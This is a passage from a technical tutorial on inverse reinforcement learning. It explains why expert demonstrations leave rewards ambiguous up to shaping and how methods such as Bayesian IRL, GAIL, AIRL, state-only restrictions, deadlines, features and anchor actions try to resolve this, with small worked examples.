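Causal entropy gives the right policy for a given reward, but it does not remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) describes the principle as selecting "the least biased explanation of the data", which is a fair description of the policy it selects but not of the reward.

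Cao and colleagues demonstrate this in a process with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a fitting algorithm the exact soft-optimal policy and the exact dynamics, and ran it from six random starting points. The fitted policies differed from the true one by about one part in ten thousand, but the fitted rewards did not match the true reward.

The learned reward depends on the initial guess. When the reward is a table with one entry per state and action, each update adds a multiple of the difference between the expert's occupancy measure and the learner's. Shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount from a given starting state, so these updates can't add shaping or remove any that was in the initial guess.

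In the three-state process, let the true reward again be 1 for a and 0 for everything else. If the algorithm starts from a table of zeros and takes plain gradient steps, it ends up with these rewards:

- 0.006 for a and −0.006 for b
- 0.055 for each step in X and −0.055 for each step in Y

An agent with this reward takes a 73% of the time, as the expert does. But under the learned reward, a's advantage over b comes almost entirely from where a leads rather than from a itself. If b later led to X as well, the agent would be almost indifferent between the two actions, whereas under the true reward a would still be better by 1.

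### A prior over rewards

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns a probability to each possible reward instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior, the probability of each reward before seeing any data, and multiplies it by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that reward. The rescaled result is the posterior. Gleave and Toyer point out that every reward compatible with the demonstrations keeps some probability if the prior gave it some.

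A posterior distribution over rewards represents the ambiguity better than a single reward does, but only the prior can separate rewards that lead to the same policy. Those rewards give the demonstrations equal likelihood, so even a million demonstrations would not change their relative odds.

For example, each of the four rewards in the three-state process could have a bell-curve prior centred on zero. One rival to the true reward is the shaped reward from earlier, which gives 1 for a, 9 for b and then −1 for every step in Y. With a standard deviation of 1, the prior makes the true reward more than 10¹⁷ times as probable as this rival, but with a standard deviation of 10, only 1.5 times as probable. The narrow prior produces the larger ratio because it assigns higher probability to small rewards. Of all the compatible rewards, it makes the list of 0.006s and 0.055s the most probable, at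 1.6 times the probability of the true reward.

A prior based on real knowledge, such as a survey of how much drivers dislike jams, would be evidence about the reward, but a bell curve picked for convenience is another convention. A practical obstacle is that, as of 2022, researchers had demonstrated the Bayesian approach only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete decision processes (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

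### The smallest reward

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues, 2025) turns the preference for small rewards into an explicit rule. The method first estimates the expert's policy by behavioural cloning. The logarithm of this policy, multiplied by the temperature, is already a compatible reward. The method then adds the shaping term that minimises the average squared reward over the states and actions that the expert visits in the long run. This shaping term is unique when the discount factor is below 1.

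The rule only works if the expert keeps returning to the same states, so suppose X and Y now lead back to S. The true reward is still 1 for a and 0 for everything else, and the expert still takes a 73% of the time. The least-squares reward is 0.15 for a, −0.40 for b, 0.13 in X and −0.36 in Y. It splits the credit about equally between the action and the state it leads to, because two moderate numbers have a smaller sum of squares than one large one. If b is rerouted to X, a is still better under this reward, but by 0.55 instead of the 1 under the true reward.

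The paper's introduction describes the result as a canonical representative of the compatible rewards and notes that these rewards remain equivalent. This is more careful than the abstract, which claims that the method "resolves" the ambiguity. The rule does provide a definite target, so one can ask how fast an estimate approaches it.

The amount of data needed to estimate the least-squares reward depends on how many dimensions the state has. If the soft Q-values are smooth (roughly, if they have two derivatives), halving the squared error takes about 4 times as much data with a four-dimensional state and about 64 times as much with a twenty-dimensional one, ignoring logarithmic factors. Belomestny and colleagues also prove that no estimator can achieve a better rate in general, even if it knows the shaping term in advance. These bounds apply to the estimate's distance from the least-squares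 reward, not from the true reward.

Other conventions would also select a single reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, among rewards that differ by shaping and S'-redistribution, exactly one minimizes any given weighted sum of squares, so each choice of weights defines its own rule. Belomestny and colleagues suggest a variant that picks the compatible reward closest to a combination of given features, which lets a designer use knowledge of what the expert is likely to care about.

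*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) instead fixes the average reward in each state, weighted by a chosen mix of actions. If the average is set to zero and the mix is even, the method assigns rewards of 0.5 to a, −0.5 to b, and 0 in X and Y for the process that returns to S. This reward reproduces the true preference for a even after b is rerouted to X. But an expert who doesn't care about the actions themselves and receives 1.11 for each visit to X would produce the same data, so the method would assign the same reward. For that expert, the reward would wrongly predict a preference for a after the rerouting, when both actions lead to X.

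## What does adversarial training recover?

Maximum-entropy methods must recompute the soft-optimal policy each time they adjust the reward. This is manageable for a small road network, but not for a simulated robot with hundreds of sensor readings and unknown dynamics. Adversarial training instead alternates small improvements to the reward and the policy, and it only needs to run the policy and observe the result. It copies experts well, but without further restrictions it recovers at most the expert's soft advantage, log π(a|s), as information about the reward. An observer could already estimate this by counting the expert's actions.

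### A game between a reward and a policy

Write E_π[r] for the expected discounted reward of a policy π, and H(π) for its discounted causal entropy. Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning then amounts to a game:

$$\max_{r}\,\min_{\pi}\; E_{\pi_E}[r] - E_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) - \psi(r)$$

The reward player chooses r to widen the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's. The policy player chooses π to close the gap, with a bonus for entropy. The last term, ψ(r), is a penalty that discourages or forbids some reward functions.

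In terms of occupancy measures ρ, the gap is the sum of r(s,a) × (ρ_E(s,a) − ρ_π(s,a)) over all states and actions. In the three-state process, where a leads from S to X and b leads from S to Y, suppose the expert now takes a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. Its occupancy measure is 0.8 for a, 0.2 for b, 7.2 for X and 1.8 for Y. For an untrained learner that picks at random, the values are 0.5, 0.5, 4.5 and 4.5. A reward of 1 for each step in X produces a gap of 2.7, and a reward of 1,000 produces a gap of 2,700. Without a penalty, the reward player can make the gap arbitrarily large as long as the occupancy measures differ. Once they are equal, the gap is zero for every reward. The learner's policy then matches the expert's too, because the probability of an action in a state is the occupancy of that state-action pair divided by the state's total occupancy.

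If the players move in the order written above, the policy player solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for every reward that the other player tries. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, prove that the players can reach the same solution in the opposite order, because the objective is concave in the reward and convex in the occupancy measure. This justifies searching for the solution by having both players take small steps. However, the proof treats rewards and occupancy measures as tables of numbers. When neural networks replace these tables, the problem is no longer convex in the network weights that the algorithm adjusts.

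Ho and Ermon also describe the policy player as looking for the highest-entropy policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. The reward is then a list of Lagrange multipliers, one for each equation ρ_π(s,a) = ρ_E(s,a). This helps explain why the game cannot determine the reward. The three-state process has four such equations, but a learner that takes a 80% of the time satisfies all of them, because each choice of a leads to nine discounted visits to X and each choice of b to nine discounted visits to Y. When equations are redundant, different multipliers can produce the same policy. A soft-optimal agent takes a 80% of the time whether the multiplier is 1.39 on a or 0.15 on each step in X. In general, a process with n states has n redundant equations, and the freedom they leave in the reward is potential shaping.

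### GAIL

Different penalties ψ lead to different algorithms. With no penalty, the learner must match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. This is a bad idea with limited data, because the learner would have to avoid every state and action missing from the demonstrations. If ψ allows only rewards that are weighted sums of chosen features, the game becomes the feature matching of Abbeel and Ng, which works in large problems but depends on a good choice of features.

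Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any reward and still works with samples. Translated from their costs into rewards, their choice is the expert's average of r − log(1 − e^{−r}), for rewards that are positive everywhere. When we subtract this from the gap, the expert's r cancels, which leaves the expert's average of log(1 − e^{−r}) minus the learner's average of r. Now define D = 1 − e^{−r}, a number between 0 and 1. The game becomes

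$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{D}\; E_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)] + E_{\pi}[\log(1 - D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

where λ is the weight on entropy. This is generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL. (In the original paper D is high on the learner's data instead of the expert's, so the formulas there look reversed.)

Without the entropy term, this is the objective of a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two models at once. The discriminator is a classifier that estimates the probability that an example is real, and the generator learns to produce examples that the discriminator classifies as real. In GAIL, the expert's state-action pairs are the real examples, and the learner's policy is the generator.

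The best discriminator for a given learner follows from one derivative. At a single state-action pair, the discriminator's part of the objective is ρ_E log D + ρ_π log(1 − D). Setting its derivative, ρ_E/D − ρ_π/(1 − D), to zero gives

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a) + \rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Against the untrained learner, D* is 0.8/1.3 = 0.62 for a and 0.2/0.7 = 0.29 for b. Substituting D* back into the objective gives, up to constants, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures. It measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are the same. So GAIL trains a policy by matching occupancy measures, and it uses the discriminator to measure the mismatch.

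During training, the log-odds of the optimal discriminator, log D* − log(1 − D*), equal log(ρ_E/ρ_π). Kang stresses that this is a density ratio, not a reward. It is 0.47 in X because the expert visits X 1.6 times as often as the untrained learner. An expert who cares only about taking action a, not about X, would produce the same 0.47.

Once the learner's policy matches the expert's, D* is 1/2 everywhere. The corresponding reward, −log(1 − D), is then log 2, or about 0.69, for every state and action, whatever the expert wanted. This is because the gap is zero under every reward when the occupancy measures are equal, so the solution is the reward that minimizes the penalty, r − log(1 − e^{−r}), and that minimum is at r = log 2. A soft-optimal expert with a constant reward would behave aimlessly, so the final discriminator contains no usable reward.

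This result is exact only when λ = 0, the setting Ho and Ermon used for all but one of their tasks. With a positive λ, the entropy bonus keeps the learner slightly more random than an expert with definite preferences. In a one-off choice between options a and b with λ = 0.1, the learner chooses option a 76% of the time instead of the expert's 80%, and the discriminator settles at 0.51 for a and 0.45 for b. The small difference between these two outputs forms a reward for the learner's policy, not the expert's.

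None of this is a failure by GAIL's own standard. *Calibrating Energy-based Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that Ho and Ermon were interested only in the policy, so they chose to bypass reward learning and did not analyze the learned reward. They argued that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms are already judged by the policies they lead to, so it makes sense to learn the policy directly.

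"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method, GAIL, on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a three-dimensional humanoid run. The experts were policies trained on a known cost function, and each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. On the larger tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0. On the humanoid, it matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while behavioural cloning never got above 60%. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations on one task, moving a simple robot arm to a target. GAIL needed about as much practice in the simulator as the experts had needed to learn from the true cost.

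### Writing the learner's probability into the discriminator

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) showed that a different form of discriminator does keep a reward. An energy-based model assigns each outcome a probability proportional to exp(−energy). The maximum-entropy model of trajectories, p(τ) = exp(R(τ))/Z, is an energy-based model whose energy is the negative of the total reward R(τ). The hard part of fitting such a model is computing Z, a sum over every possible trajectory.

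The best discriminator between expert and learner trajectories is p(τ)/(p(τ) + q(τ)), where q is the learner's distribution. An ordinary GAN has to learn this whole fraction because it cannot compute q. In reinforcement learning we know the learner's policy, so we can fill in q and learn only the rest:

$$D(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)/Z}{\exp R(\tau)/Z + q(\tau)}$$

The learner's probability also includes the unknown dynamics, but the same factors appear in the expert's probability and cancel. The discriminator is optimal when exp R(τ)/Z equals the expert's distribution. This target does not change as the learner improves, which Finn and colleagues suggest could make training more stable.

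They prove that training this discriminator is the same as fitting the maximum-entropy model by maximum likelihood. The best value of Z for the discriminator is an estimate of the true sum, and with that value the gradient for R is the maximum-likelihood gradient. The learner's training signal, log D − log(1 − D), is R(τ) − log q(τ) minus a constant, so the learner maximises reward plus entropy. According to *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (2020), GAIL matches how often the policies visit state-action pairs, while the other 2016 method matches distributions over whole trajectories.

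Finn and colleagues say that in GAIL the cost "remains implicit within the discriminator and cannot be recovered". When the policy matches the expert perfectly, the cost is not even implicit there, because the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 regardless of the expert.

Using whole trajectories makes Z hard to estimate in practice. The algorithm estimates it by importance sampling, running the learner and weighting each trajectory by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under the learner. For example, a task might have 100 separate choices between a and b, with the expert taking a 80% of the time and the learner 50%. With the correct reward, each a multiplies the trajectory's weight by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and each b multiplies it by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average weight is 1, but a typical run, with fifty of each, has a weight of 0.64⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10 billion. Nearly all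 of the average comes from runs with around eighty a's, and the learner produces eighty or more only about once in two billion runs. An estimate from a few thousand runs would therefore be far too low, and an occasional run with unusually many a's would change it enormously. The weights for a single choice vary far less, since they are only 1.6 and 0.4.

Finn and colleagues reduce this variance by mixing expert trajectories into the sample, so that no weight can exceed 2 when the current model is used to estimate the expert's probabilities. But a discriminator applied to all 100 choices together can separate expert runs from the learner's too easily. In this example, a typical expert run is about 200 million times as probable under the expert's policy as under the learner's, so a good discriminator assigns every run a probability close to 0 or 1. The learner gets one score for the whole run,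 with little indication of which choices to change.

### Training on single steps

Finn and colleagues' paper was theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried the method and found that whole trajectories led to very poor learning. They replaced trajectories with single steps:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a) + \pi(a|s)}$$

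Here f is a learned function and π is the learner's current policy. The full method, AIRL, goes on to split f into a reward term and a shaping term, but the basic game is the same. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Run the learner's policy and record the states and actions.
2. Train f so that D classifies these pairs as the learner's and the demonstrations as the expert's.
3. Compute the signal log D − log(1 − D) for the learner's steps.
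4. Change the policy a little, so that it collects more of this signal.

The two terms in the signal have the same denominator, which cancels:

$$\log D - \log(1-D) = \log\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\pi(a|s)} = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s)$$

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, so maximising the signal is soft reinforcement learning with f as the reward.

Suppose the learner in the three-state process starts at 50% and step 2 finds the best discriminator each time. The table shows what happens at S as the learner improves.

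| Learner takes a | D for a | D for b | Signal for a | Signal for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.47 | −0.92 |
| 60% | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.29 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 | −0.41 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

The training signal favours action a while the learner takes it less often than the expert does, and falls to zero when their policies match. f stays at −0.22 for a and −1.61 for b throughout. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, f still distinguishes the two actions at the end of training, because the formula for D already accounts for the learner's policy.

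Elsewhere f does change during training. The best f for a given learner is log π_E(a|s) plus the log of the ratio of the expert's visit frequency in that state to the learner's. Both always start in S, so the second term is zero there, but it starts at 0.47 in X and −0.92 in Y. It disappears in those states only when the learner matches the expert. Kang makes the related point that the single-step discriminator is a local substitute for the trajectory version and does not follow from it exactly. An exact single-step classifier would have to account for all the histories that can lead to each step.

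The terms in X and Y also show why the policy must change slowly. Suppose the learner solved the whole soft reinforcement learning problem in the first round, with f as its reward. It would collect 0.47 for every step in X and −0.92 for every step in Y, so it would take b only about once in a million runs. Because the learner would almost never visit Y, the next discriminator would assign about 12 to every step there, and the learner would switch to b almost every time. Small policy updates avoid these swings. Ho and Ermon, and later Fu and colleagues, used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy can move in one update.

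### What f contains at the optimum

When the learner has matched the expert, D is 1/2 everywhere. That requires exp f(s,a) = π_E(a|s), so

$$f(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s)$$

which is the expert's soft advantage. In the three-state process, f is log 0.8 = −0.22 for a, log 0.2 = −1.61 for b, and zero in X and Y.

These numbers encode only that the expert takes a four times as often as b, not why. f would be the same whether the expert receives 1.39 for a itself or 0.15 for each step in X.

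Unlike the rewards that depended on an algorithm's starting point, this optimum is unique, but only because the discriminator's form selects the compatible reward under which every state has value zero. This choice is a convention, like the least-squares rule, and Rawat and Rust call the result a "trivial estimator" of the reward. Kang adds that economists have computed the same quantity from choice frequencies since Hotz and Miller's 1993 work.

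Even this result assumes that the game reaches its equilibrium, where the learner's policy equals the expert's, and that the discriminator is flexible enough to represent the optimal f. If either assumption fails, f partly describes the current learner or the limits of the network. The first is a serious assumption in practice because adversarial training can fail to converge or can settle on a poor solution, as Kang notes.

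Adversarial training gives the learner a signal in the states it reaches by mistake, which pushes it back towards the expert's usual states. Behavioural cloning gives no such signal, so there is a reason to use adversarial training even if it recovers only log π_E and cloning fits the same probabilities directly. Finn and colleagues give another reason, which applies when the policy is too simple to represent everything the expert does. Suppose half the demonstrations steer left around a tree and half steer right, and the policy can represent only a bell curve around a single steering angle. Maximum likelihood centres the curve on the tree, whereas adversarial training tends to settle on one side, which loses variety but produces sensible driving.

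Adversarial training makes it practical to search for a good policy in large problems with unknown dynamics, but it doesn't reduce the reward ambiguity. It also requires an environment or simulator in which to run the policy, because the discriminator needs fresh data from each new version. A health researcher who has only a fixed log of treatment decisions therefore can't use it directly.

### Imitation scores

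Fu and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks that were standard benchmarks in 2017. Each method received 50 demonstrations from a policy trained on the true reward. AIRL's reward term could depend on both state and action. The scores are average true rewards over five runs, so higher is better.

| | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trajectories | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
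| GAIL | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

The Ant is a four-legged robot that has to run forwards. A random policy scores −108.1 on this task. GAIL closes 89% of the gap between that score and the expert's, AIRL 82%, and the whole-trajectory method 35%. Fu and colleagues call the difference between GAIL and AIRL negligible. This is fair, since each is ahead on two of the four tasks, although there were only five runs and the table gives only averages. They attribute the whole-trajectory method's poor results to overfitting. With 50 demonstrations, its discriminator has only 50 expert examples to learn from, while a single-step discriminator can use every step of every demonstration.

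Fu and colleagues took the tie between AIRL and GAIL as evidence against the belief that learning a reward makes imitation less efficient. But they concede that these experiments are in a sense "testing on the training set", since the learner is scored in the environment where the expert gave its demonstrations. Scoring well there doesn't show that AIRL's reward is right, because GAIL does as well with a discriminator that ends up containing no reward.

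## When does a restricted reward class make the reward unique?

When adversarial training reaches its equilibrium, f equals the expert's soft advantage, which mixes the reward for an action with the value of everything that follows. Fu and colleagues try to separate the two by building f from two learned functions:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

g should hold the reward, and h should absorb any shaping. The discriminator has the same form as before, and training adjusts g and h together. After training, the user keeps g as the learned reward and discards h.

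If the true reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s') − V(s). This has the same form as f, so g = r and h = V fit the expert perfectly. But the discriminator depends only on f, and other pairs of g and h might give the same f.

### Splitting f is not enough

AIRL can also run with a g that depends on the action. In that case h does nothing to reduce the ambiguity. As Kang points out, we can pick any function h at all and set

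$$g(s,a) = \log \pi_E(a|s) - \gamma h(s') + h(s)$$

where s' is the state that a leads to. The h terms cancel inside f, which leaves log π_E(a|s) every time.

Take the original three-state process, in which the agent stays in X or Y forever, and an expert who takes a 80% of the time. Every row of this table gives the same f:

| What g suggests about the expert | h in S, X, Y | g for a | g for b | g in X | g in Y |
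|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes both actions, b more | 0, 0, 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes taking a | 1.61, 0, 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Likes being in X | 1.61, 1.54, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Likes being in Y but hates going there | 1.61, 0, 100 | 1.39 | −90 | 0 | 10 |

Neither the data nor the training objective favours one row over another. Fu and colleagues compared a state-only g with an action-dependent g in small random processes with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. AIRL recovered that reward up to a constant with the state-only g, but returned a shaped advantage with the action-dependent g.

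### Disentangled rewards

Fu and colleagues want g to be a *disentangled* reward. A reward r' is disentangled with respect to a set of dynamics if it leads to the same optimal policy (soft-optimal, in their setting) as the true reward r under every dynamics in the set. They prove two theorems about this property.

Theorem 5.1 applies when the true reward depends only on the state and the environment meets the decomposability condition. If inverse reinforcement learning then finds a state-only reward that explains the expert, that reward is disentangled with respect to *all* dynamics.

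Conversely, Theorem 5.2 states that a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only. A simple argument shows why such a reward cannot depend on the action. If the dynamics take every action in a state to the same next state, an agent with a state-only reward is indifferent between the actions, but an agent whose reward varies with the action is not, so their policies differ.

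As worded, Theorem 5.2 is too strong. A true reward that depends on the action is disentangled from the dynamics, since it gives the same optimal policy as itself under any dynamics. The appendix avoids this case by assuming a state-only true reward. Even then, r(s) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state and still gives the right policy under all dynamics, by the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues. Theorem 5.2 is therefore a good reason to be wary of *learned* rewards that depend on the action, but it doesn't show whether an expert's goals concern only states.

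### Why linked states pin down the reward

Two states are linked if some state can lead to both of them in one step, possibly through different actions. If X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. The decomposability condition requires all states to be linked to each other.

Kang gives a proof for deterministic dynamics. It assumes that the true reward, g and h depend only on the state, that all states are linked, and that training has reached an exact equilibrium, so that f equals the soft advantage on every possible move.

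1. At equilibrium, g(s) + γh(s') − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s') − V(s) for every move from s to s'.
2. Write δ(s) = g(s) − r(s) for the error in the reward and Δ(s) = h(s) − V(s) for the error in the value. Subtracting one side from the other gives δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s') = 0.
3. The part δ(s) − Δ(s) doesn't depend on the action. So Δ(s') must be the same for every state that s can lead to.
4. Any two linked states therefore have the same Δ. Since all states are linked, Δ equals a single constant c everywhere.
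5. Putting c back into the equation gives δ(s) = c − γc.

The result is

$$g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)c, \qquad h(s) = V(s) + c.$$

The learned reward equals the true one plus a constant, and the constant changes no policy under any dynamics. (This assumes that the agent keeps receiving the constant after it has finished its task. A positive constant that stops at the finish would reward dawdling.)

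Random dynamics weaken step 3, because the equation then constrains only averages over next states. Cao and colleagues also complain that Fu and colleagues never say precisely what role the choice of actions plays in their condition. Random transitions can link every state even when there is only one action, in which case the expert's behavior reveals nothing about the reward.

Fu and colleagues say the condition holds in all their experimental environments. They add that one can satisfy it by letting the agent choose to stay put in any state, provided it can travel between all states. This works because a state that leads both to itself and to its neighbours links them all. Kang, however, notes that the condition routinely fails in deterministic systems that have little branching or regions the agent cannot leave. When it fails, each separate group of linked states gets its own constant.

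The three-state process is one of the failures. X and Y are linked through S, so a state-only g must be 0.15 higher at X than at Y. But no state leads to S, so step 3 does not constrain Δ(S), and g(S) could take any value. This ambiguity is harmless unless some change lets the agent return to S.

### A ferry that always crosses

A subtler failure occurs when the agent can reach every state but must move through groups of states in a fixed order. Suppose a ferry serves two landings on the west bank of a river (states x) and two on the east bank (states y), and every move takes it to either landing on the opposite bank. The landings on each bank are linked to each other, but no landing can lead to both banks in a single move.

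With γ = 0.9, adding −0.9 to the reward at both west landings and +1 at both east landings doesn't change the pilot's behavior. If the pilot starts in the west, the total reward stays the same, because the first two steps add −0.9 + 0.9 × 1 = 0 and every later pair of steps also adds 0. If the pilot starts in the east, the total rises by 1 at the first step and the later changes cancel. Both results hold whatever route the pilot takes. We can therefore learn from the pilot's choices which landing is better on each bank, but we can't tell whether one bank is better than the other.

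Now let the true reward be 0.5 at each west landing and 0 in the east. A learner could return −0.4 in the west and 1 in the east, which fits the data perfectly and depends only on the state. Then the ferry company starts to allow boats to wait on the east bank. For a boat that is already there, the two plans are worth:

| | Keep crossing | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.37 | 0 |
| Learned reward | 3.37 | 10 |

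An agent that maximises the learned reward ties up on the east bank and collects the spurious +1 at every step, but earns nothing the pilot cared about.

Demonstrations from an environment that already allowed waiting would have exposed the error. In the east, a soft-optimal pilot would wait on 32% of turns under the true reward but 60% under the learned one. A self-loop at a single east landing would be enough, because that landing could then lead to both itself and the west bank, which would link the two groups and force them to share one constant.

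According to Cao and colleagues, the condition fails whenever there are two sets of states such that the agent is in the first set at one step exactly when it is in the second at the next, unless each set contains every state. If the sets don't overlap, we can add any constant c to the rewards in the first set and subtract c/γ from those in the second. In the ferry example, c = −0.9.

### Rewards that ignore the action

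Cao and colleagues prove that, for deterministic dynamics and a state-only true reward, the data determine the reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. However, the true reward may not be state-only.

The ferry pilot might prefer short crossings. Suppose each west landing lies directly opposite one of the east landings, and the pilot usually goes straight across. No state-only reward can explain this behavior. Under such a reward, the odds of choosing one east landing over the other depend only on the difference between their values, so the odds must be the same from both west landings.

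This means the assumption is partly testable. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward exists only if a single list of state values V satisfies, under deterministic dynamics,

$$\log \pi(a|s) - \log \pi(b|s) = \gamma\big(V(s'_a) - V(s'_b)\big)$$

for every state s and every pair of actions a and b, where s'_a and s'_b are the states they lead to. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so a typical policy fails the test. Cao and colleagues suggest using the least-squares solution in that case, which in some sense minimises how much the reward depends on the action. That is a reasonable fallback, although it brings back the sort of convention that the restriction was supposed to replace.

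Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. AIRL with an action-dependent reward roughly tied with GAIL on four benchmarks, and the state-only version scored lower on all four. The drop was small on Swimmer, from 139.1 to 136.4, but on Half-Cheetah the score fell from 1839.8 to 891.9. Fu and colleagues don't explain the gap. A plausible reason is that such benchmarks usually penalize the robot for the effort of its movements, and a reward that depends only on states can't represent that penalty directly.

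### Rewards that stay fixed until a deadline

In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) let the reward depend on the action and instead assume that the task ends after a known number of steps, the reward function is the same at every step, and the dynamics are deterministic.

If the dynamics are deterministic and the starting state is fixed, the maximum-entropy trajectory formula describes a soft-optimal expert exactly. The expert's behaviour therefore determines every trajectory's total reward, up to one shared constant. Each total gives a linear equation in the single-step rewards, so enough different trajectories determine those rewards.

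Kim and colleagues turn this into a condition on cycles, which are paths that return to where they started. If the agent can get from every state-action pair to every other, the rewards are unique for long enough tasks exactly when no number above 1 divides the length of every cycle. The ferry fails this condition because every round trip takes an even number of crossings. One option to stay put is again enough, since it creates a cycle of length 1. In their example, a neuroscientist who wants to infer what mice care about from their movements in a maze with cheese and traps should give the mice a way to stay still.

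This condition is weaker than linking all states. Cao and colleagues give an example, for another purpose, in which A leads to B or C, C leads only to B, and B leads only to A. It passes the test of Kim and colleagues because it has cycles of two and three steps. But A is not linked to any other state, because the only state that leads to A leads nowhere else. In an endless task with γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 in B and −1 in A changes no choice, since every visit to B is immediately followed by a visit to A, where the discounted −1 cancels the 0.9. With a deadline, an agent that reaches B on the last step keeps the 0.9 without incurring the −1. The expert's choices near the end would therefore reveal the extra reward.

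So the deadline provides information that an endless task does not. But the expert must know the deadline and plan for it, and the observer must estimate a separate policy for each time step. Cao and colleagues note that this estimation takes many complete runs, whereas one very long run can be enough in an endless task.

### Rewards built from known features

A designer might instead assume, as Abbeel and Ng did, that the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features. This replaces one unknown per state and action with one unknown per feature. Two sets of weights still explain the same soft-optimal expert if their rewards differ only by shaping. This rarely happens by accident when there are few features and many choices, but using few features doesn't guarantee a unique reward.

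The commuter from earlier shows the problem. Counting discounted time in units of ten minutes, the ring road takes 2.8 on average and the back streets take 3.7. The ring road also brings 0.18 discounted jams. If time is the only feature, the observed gap of 0.9 between the Q-values gives a weight of −1, which is correct. If jams are a feature too, there is one equation for two weights:

$$-0.9\,w_{\text{time}} + 0.18\,w_{\text{jam}} = 0.9$$

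Weights of −1 for time and 0 for jams satisfy it, and so do −2 for time and −5 for each jam. Drivers with these two sets of weights behave identically until the roadworks make jams more common. After that, the driver who only minds the time still takes the ring road on 14% of evenings, while the driver who also minds jams takes it on less than 0.1%. A second junction with a different mix of time and jams would determine both weights.

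Leaving jams off the list would also settle the time weight. Feature lists usually make rewards unique in this way, by omitting features. Fu and colleagues make a similar assumption in their continuous control experiments, where g is a linear function of its inputs and h is a two-layer neural network. A simple g is less likely to include shaping, provided the true reward is about that simple.

### An action with a known payoff

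Economists usually fix the reward of one action in every state. Kang traces this approach to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar and calls that action an anchor. In the example of a bus company deciding when to replace its engines, the anchor is replacement, and its payoff is the price of a new engine.

A soft-optimal policy leaves one free number per state, namely V(s), and an anchor supplies one equation per state. Suppose the anchor action a₀ pays 0. Putting r(s, a₀) = 0 into the formula for compatible rewards gives

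$$V(s) = -\log \pi(a_0|s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a_0)\,V(s').$$

V is the value of an agent that always takes the anchor action a₀ and receives −log π(a₀|s) in each state s, so it has exactly one solution when γ is below 1. Once V is known, the same formula gives the reward of every other action. The method works with random dynamics and action-dependent rewards, and it doesn't require linked states.

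In the three-state process, let b be the anchor in S, and let staying put be the anchor in X and Y. Then V is 0 in X and Y, V(S) = −log 0.2 = 1.61, and the reward for a is log 0.8 + 1.61 = 1.39. This reward is correct if the expert likes taking a for its own sake. If the expert instead receives 0.15 for every step in X, the payoff assumed in X and the reward for a are both wrong. If the process then changes so that b also leads to X, the anchored reward still predicts that the expert takes a 80% of the time, but the real expert would be indifferent between a and b.

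Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. This is true for behaviour in the original environment, where every soft-optimal policy has exactly one reward with the assumed anchor payoffs. But to predict behaviour in a changed environment, the assumed payoffs must be correct. For example, a bus company may lose more by taking a bus off the road to replace its engine in a busy month. If the anchor payoff includes only the price of the engine, omitting that loss distorts the estimated cost of running the bus.

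Each of these restrictions replaces missing data with an assumption, and some assumptions are easier to test against the data. A pilot's preference for short crossings can contradict a state-only reward, and a feature list can fail to reproduce the observed choices. Behaviour in a single environment cannot contradict an anchor, because some reward consistent with the anchor always fits. The anchor's payoff has to come from outside the demonstrations, such as from an invoice for the engine.

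## What goes wrong when transitions are random?

The proof that AIRL recovers a state-only reward assumes deterministic dynamics, and random dynamics break it in two places. First, AIRL's score depends on the next state that occurred, while the soft advantage depends only on the average over next states, so the true reward may no longer give the best discriminator. Second, even a score that uses this average can leave some shaping undetected.

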